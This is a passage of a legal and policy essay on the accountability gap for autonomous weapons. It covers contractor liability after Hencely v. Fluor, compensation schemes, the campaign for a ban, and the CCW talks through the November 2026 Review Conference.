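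On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to revive the suit in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the combatant activities exception does not itself apply to suits against contractors. *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the act the suit is about. Thomas was willing to assume that the government's interest in controlling its battlefield decisions can block some other claims, but only where the contractor's conduct can fairly count as the military's own conduct or decision.

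Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the Constitution gives the conduct of war to the federal government alone, so state tort law cannot regulate it. Because Fluor had said it would blame the military, Alito expected the trial to examine why commanders let a former Taliban member onto the base, with officers testifying and the parties demanding sensitive documents. A weapon manufacturer would have the same incentive to blame the officer who launched the weapon.

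The ruling makes Docherty's caveat about off-the-shelf weapons more important. In 2015, a company that sold the army a standard model might have lost the protection of *Boyle* and still escaped liability because the deaths occurred in combat. After *Hencely*, the fact that the deaths occurred in combat is not enough by itself to protect the company. Thomas also noted that *Boyle* generally gives no protection for a stock model, or for a defect that the government's specifications did not address. He repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. State law can still require the manufacturer to add a safety feature, because doing so would not break the contract.

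An order for an autonomous weapon might similarly specify how accurately the weapon must recognise enemy trucks, but leave the company to choose the training images and decide what the software does when it is unsure. The company could have included more pictures of minibuses without breaking its contract, so the families could try to sue over its choice of images. If the army had instead ordered a weapon that attacks every large vehicle on a road, and the company had built exactly that, Boyle would probably still protect the company.

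The manufacturer's best reply is that the strike was the military's own act. That was easy to argue in *Koohi*, where a ship's crew decided to fire at the airliner, but nobody in the army chose to target the minibus. The lack of a human decision, which makes it so hard to prosecute anyone, might therefore weaken the manufacturer's defence in a civil suit. A court could still treat the weapon's choice of target as the army's own act because the army launched the weapon, and *Hencely* does not settle the point.

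The Supreme Court did not mention *Koohi* or *Bentzlin*, although Fluor had cited *Koohi* in its *Brief for Respondents* (2025). The Congressional Research Service wrote in *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...* (2026) that the ruling displaced the tests used by other appeals courts as well as the one that heard Hencely's case. Its two examples did not include the Ninth Circuit, whose test already referred to authorised military action, as the service had explained in *Are State Tort Claims Against Military Contractors Preempted?* (2025). *Koohi* may therefore survive for cases in which a person picks the target. The wartime ground in *Bentzlin* looks more vulnerable, because it would protect a company that built a missile badly, which no government asks for. The secrecy ground does not depend on either exception.

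Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), Robert Wagman of Bracewell said the decision "does not change anything", while S. Vance Wittie of Faegre Drinker expected contractors to need a close link between their conduct and a specific federal policy. In *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability in Hencely v. Fluor*, the law firm Miller & Chevalier suggested that the unusual facts might limit the ruling. Fluor provided services, not weapons, the victim was an American soldier, and the Army itself had found that the company broke its rules. The ruling leaves the government's immunity intact, so Hencely could not sue the Army.

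Companies can also adapt. Miller & Chevalier advises contractors to gather evidence that the government approved how they work, and to seek insurance or a government promise to cover their losses. A weapon manufacturer might ask the army to review and approve its training data, which could bring the manufacturer back under Boyle's protection. Congress could also restore the wider immunity by statute.

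Military secrecy does not always protect a contractor. Bloomberg Law reports that the contractor CACI argued, without success, that secrecy had denied it a fair trial against former Abu Ghraib detainees who accused it of torture. A suit by the six families against the manufacturer is still unlikely to succeed, but "virtually impossible" is now too strong a description, though it is still fair for a suit against the US Army.

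### Compensation without a culprit

A no-fault scheme would avoid most of these obstacles. The families would file a claim with the government that used the weapon and would have to prove only that the weapon had harmed them. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines this way, and scholars have proposed similar schemes for self-driving cars.

Human Rights Watch rejects no-fault compensation as a substitute for accountability. Docherty doubts that many governments would agree to it, which is an odd objection because she is asking the same governments to give up the weapons altogether. She adds that such schemes usually support risky products that society values, and doubts that autonomous weapons deserve this support. Her main objection is that compensation without fault assigns no blame and does little to deter harm.

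The US response to the destruction of Flight 655 supports Docherty's argument. According to a concurring judge in *Koohi*, the United States paid the passengers' estates but deliberately did not acknowledge any wrongdoing. Docherty sees a similar weakness in the voluntary payments that armies have made to civilian victims in Iraq and Afghanistan, because families receive money but no acknowledgment that the killing was wrong.

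Crootof's *War Torts* proposes a remedy that meets part of this objection. A state would be responsible for serious violations of international humanitarian law by its autonomous weapons, and would owe compensation even if no individual had committed a crime. She compares the proposal to the development of modern tort law during the Industrial Revolution, when dangerous machines created new kinds of accidents.

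The six families would have to show that the strike was a serious violation, which a no-fault scheme would not require. If they succeeded, they would get a finding that the state had wronged them. Docherty considers recognizing that victims were wronged to be part of accountability. Large enough payments might also deter careless use of the weapons.

War torts would not satisfy her demand for personal blame, because the judgment would be against a country. But if everyone involved took proper care, it is hard to see whom a court could fairly condemn, and Crootof's remedy seems to give the families nearly everything they can reasonably ask for. If someone was reckless, war torts would leave that person unpunished unless criminal law also changed.

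Finding a court is harder. The families could not use the FTCA against the United States, and a court in their own country would usually have to respect American immunity. Crootof's rule would therefore work only if states accepted a tribunal or claims body that could order them to pay, and the states most likely to use autonomous weapons would have the most to lose by agreeing.

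## 2015 to November 2026: the call for a ban and how the campaign used the argument

*Mind the Gap* responds to the accountability gap by calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, rather than for changes to the law on criminal and civil liability. It recommends that states prohibit the development, production and use of these weapons, both through a binding international treaty and through national laws and policies.

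### The case against regulation

Human Rights Watch rejects a milder treaty that would allow the weapons only in certain places or for certain purposes, mainly because it expects the limits to fail in practice. It quotes Michael Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, who had remarked that not every battlespace contains civilians, and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, who had mentioned strikes on mobile nuclear missile launchers as a possible use.

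Its example is cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Even generally responsible armies used them widely in populated areas, although their defenders used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert. Likewise, an army that bought an autonomous weapon to hunt tanks in the desert might send it down the minibus's road once the army was losing.

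The example of cluster munitions is good evidence that armies don't confine a weapon to the uses its defenders have in mind. It is weaker evidence against regulation, because no treaty before 2008 restricted cluster munitions to deserts. Armies had only the general rules on civilian harm to interpret, and nobody knows whether they would have kept to a specific limit.

Docherty also expects the weapons to spread to repressive governments and armed groups, which could override any restrictions in the software. Those governments and groups are the least likely to respect a ban. She replies that a ban would stop the weapons from existing, and that it would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to argue about whether an area counted as populated.

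That was more convincing when an autonomous weapon seemed likely to be an expensive machine from a large arms company. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which wants a treaty, told NPR in November 2026 that individuals and criminal groups could already buy or build some autonomous weapons. An inspector examining a drone may also be unable to tell whether a person approves its targets, since a software update could quickly change that.

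Docherty argues that a ban would also stigmatise the weapons, and so influence countries that never joined the treaty. The evidence from the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions is mixed. More than 100 countries belong to it, but the United States, which never joined, sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025.

Her last reason comes from the accountability argument. If a treaty permits some uses, the weapons will sometimes kill people unlawfully during those uses, and the victims' families will again find nobody to prosecute or sue. This is true, but a ban avoids the problem only as long as everyone obeys it.

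A ban could still help if an army broke it and its weapon attacked the minibus. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions require their members to punish prohibited activities with criminal penalties. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would make the launch itself a crime. A prosecutor would have to prove that the officer knowingly launched a banned weapon, which is much easier than proving that he or she intended or foresaw six deaths. But a regulatory treaty could do something similar by making it a crime to launch the weapon outside a permitted area.

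### The opposing case

Schmitt had replied to *Losing Humanity* in 2013, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He distinguishes a weapon that is unlawful in itself from a lawful weapon used unlawfully. A weapon that can recognise a tank in an empty desert is not unlawful in itself, even if sending it into a town would be a crime.

On accountability, Schmitt points out that a person still decides how to program the weapon. Someone who programs it to commit war crimes is responsible for them, and so is a commander who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing to stop the weapon's use. Docherty largely agrees about deliberate crimes, but she is worried about the minibus case, which Schmitt's answer does not cover because nobody programmed the weapon to attack the minibus.

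In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue that trials are only one way to make armies obey the law of war. They say that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would harm fewer civilians. They put more weight on the responsibility of the state and its armed forces, which shows in how an army plans its operations and writes its rules of engagement.

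They also doubt that a ban would work. They expect autonomy to arrive through small improvements to existing weapons, with no obvious point at which a weapon becomes autonomous. They want states instead to gradually build up shared expectations, which need not be legally binding.

If human gunners would mistakenly destroy ten minibuses on a certain road in a year, and autonomous weapons only four, a ban for the sake of accountability would lead to six more minibuses full of passengers being destroyed. Few of the gunners' ten mistakes would end in a conviction anyway. Nobody has such figures, and Bo doubts that anyone could collect them. Human Rights Watch would reject the assumption that machines would make fewer mistakes, because it expects them to be worse than people at recognising civilians. If it is right, the main reason for a ban is that the weapons would kill more civilians, and accountability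 is secondary.

A ban does not follow from the accountability gap alone, because states could close part of the gap in other ways. They could let the International Criminal Court convict officers for recklessness, or accept the kind of claims body that Crootof's proposal requires. Docherty objects that no-fault compensation assigns no blame, but that objection does not apply to a conviction for recklessness.

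When everyone took proper care, no one is guilty, and no reform can change that. Anyone who argues for a ban from such cases has to believe that an army may risk harm for which no one is guilty when it uses artillery, but not when it uses machines that choose their own targets. That belief needs support from another objection, such as the claim that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity.

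### How the campaign used the argument

Non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator, so a coalition was ready to use *Mind the Gap* when delegates met in Geneva in April 2015. The report's cover has a courtroom cartoon by Russell Christian, which is easier to grasp than the legal analysis. Docherty also made the argument in statements to delegates and in articles for general readers.

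The later reports by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic kept the accountability argument but relied on it less. *Making the Case* (2016) defends it against critics, but as one part of a much broader case for a ban. *Heed the Call* (2018) builds its case on the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people when no specific treaty applies. The report argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate both because machines have no compassion and cannot respect human dignity. This argument does not depend on the accountability gap.

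*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) made accountability more prominent again and also considered police use of autonomous weapons. The report examines the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, along with the principles of human dignity and non-discrimination. Accountability appears mainly under the right to a remedy, which was already its strongest legal basis in 2015. But it is now one of six concerns, and *Mind the Gap* gave no comparable attention to the concern that software may discriminate by misjudging some groups of people more often than others.

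The campaign's website shows a similar order of priorities. The menu beside Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* has headings for race, gender and "digital dehumanisation", the treatment of people as data. It has a general heading for problems with the weapons but none for accountability.

The campaign's central demand changed as well. In November 2019 it published *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which proposes a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor data. The treaty would impose a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It would ban weapons that are unacceptable in themselves, including those that use sensor data to target people, and set obligations meant to keep the rest under human control.

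The wide scope helps explain the change. A treaty that covers every such weapon also covers missile defences that many armies already use and few campaigners want to abolish, so it cannot ban everything it covers. A ban on only the worst weapons would not secure human control over the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, recommended a similar mix of prohibitions and restrictions in 2021. When Brazil's ambassador Flávio Damico, chairing the CCW's expert group, circulated a draft with both prohibitions and regulations, Stop Killer Robots welcomed it as a possible basis for a binding treaty.

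The new demand is formally consistent with the 2015 report, because Docherty's definition never included weapons under meaningful human control. But the treaty would have to regulate weapons close to the boundary of that definition. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each target, as staff reportedly did with Lavender, might satisfy a weak rule on human control. If the weapon then attacked the minibus, the families would still have many of the same difficulties finding someone to blame, even though the weapon was legal.

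### What states said about responsibility

The CCW's members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, and then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

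Supporters and opponents of a ban can both accept that a machine cannot be accountable. Docherty could conclude that states should not allow the machine if no human is guilty either, while the British government could conclude that a human is always accountable. British military doctrine from 2011 placed legal responsibility on the last person to issue the command authorising a specific activity. In April 2015 the Foreign Office told The Guardian that it saw no need for a ban because international humanitarian law already provided sufficient regulation.

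On the British view, the officer who launched the weapon is responsible for the attack on the minibus. An inquiry should therefore question that officer first, but this responsibility does not establish the guilty state of mind that a criminal court would need. Britain's claim that existing law has no gap is convincing only if "responsible" means something less than "liable to punishment".

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's description of a system that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari notes that this description could cover a changing network of sensors and software, in which case it might not be possible to determine in advance which parts made up the weapon. This could make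 responsibility harder to trace. If a sensor on one vehicle spotted the minibus and a program elsewhere classified it as a truck, investigators would first have to work out which components belonged to the weapon and who was in charge of each.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises the rest of the report in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The experts repeated that responsibility cannot pass to machines. They called for a responsible human chain of command and for appropriate limits on a weapon's types of target, operating time and area of operation. They also wanted people to be able to switch the weapon off where feasible, and they called for measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too readily.

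These measures could do more for accountability than the sentence about machines. An officer who launched the weapon with no limit on its area or duration would have broken a specific rule, whether or not anyone foresaw the attack on the minibus. But this would help a prosecutor only if the rule were binding and breaking it were a crime. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the experts to remove a phrase that presented such measures as additions to states' legal obligations, because the campaign wanted the measures to become obligations themselves.

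The experts' final text does not ban weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, although the ICRC said such a ban had broad support, according to 日本時事新聞. This may be the most important omission for the accountability gap, because the hardest cases are those in which a careful officer could not have known what the weapon would do.

It is hard to say how much *Mind the Gap* contributed to this. Docherty put the argument to CCW delegates, but Sparrow and Heyns had made similar points before her, and governments that oppose a ban say the same about machines as those that support one. The wording of the guiding principle is therefore not evidence that the 2015 report changed any government's mind.

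### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference about every five years. Campaigners had hoped that the one on 16 to 21 November 2026 would open treaty negotiations, which the December 2021 conference had failed to do. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued in September that the experts' report understated their progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

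On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine countries, including China, abstained. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

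However, the CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Delegates considered three main proposals. The United States wanted non-binding guidance, arguing that states could revise it easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty within a year. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower version of that plan from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer. The table, based on 日本時事新聞, compares these proposals with the decision.

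| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | New protocol (a treaty within the CCW) | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome, describes the last night in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" in stages. At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate,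 by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still refused, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The experts' 2021 mandate was already to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reproduced in UN, 2022), and their 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). They must now write the instrument itself and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. This is some progress, but the experts still work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028, just as Russia blocked negotiations in 2026.

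The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement (Reuters, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), and Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing" (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026).

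Accountability was part of the public argument that week. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law", and The Next Web put the first half of the sentence in a headline. But Hinds also said that the commander remains accountable, which is closer to the British position than to Docherty's. The dispute that decided the outcome was about whether to negotiate at all, and none of the accounts of it suggests that accountability affected whether Russia gave way or held out.

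The experts will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW. Supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions took that route after the CCW failed to produce a ban on either weapon. A treaty negotiated this way could include the ban Docherty asked for, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. If they stayed out, its influence on them would depend largely on the stigma she predicted in 2015.
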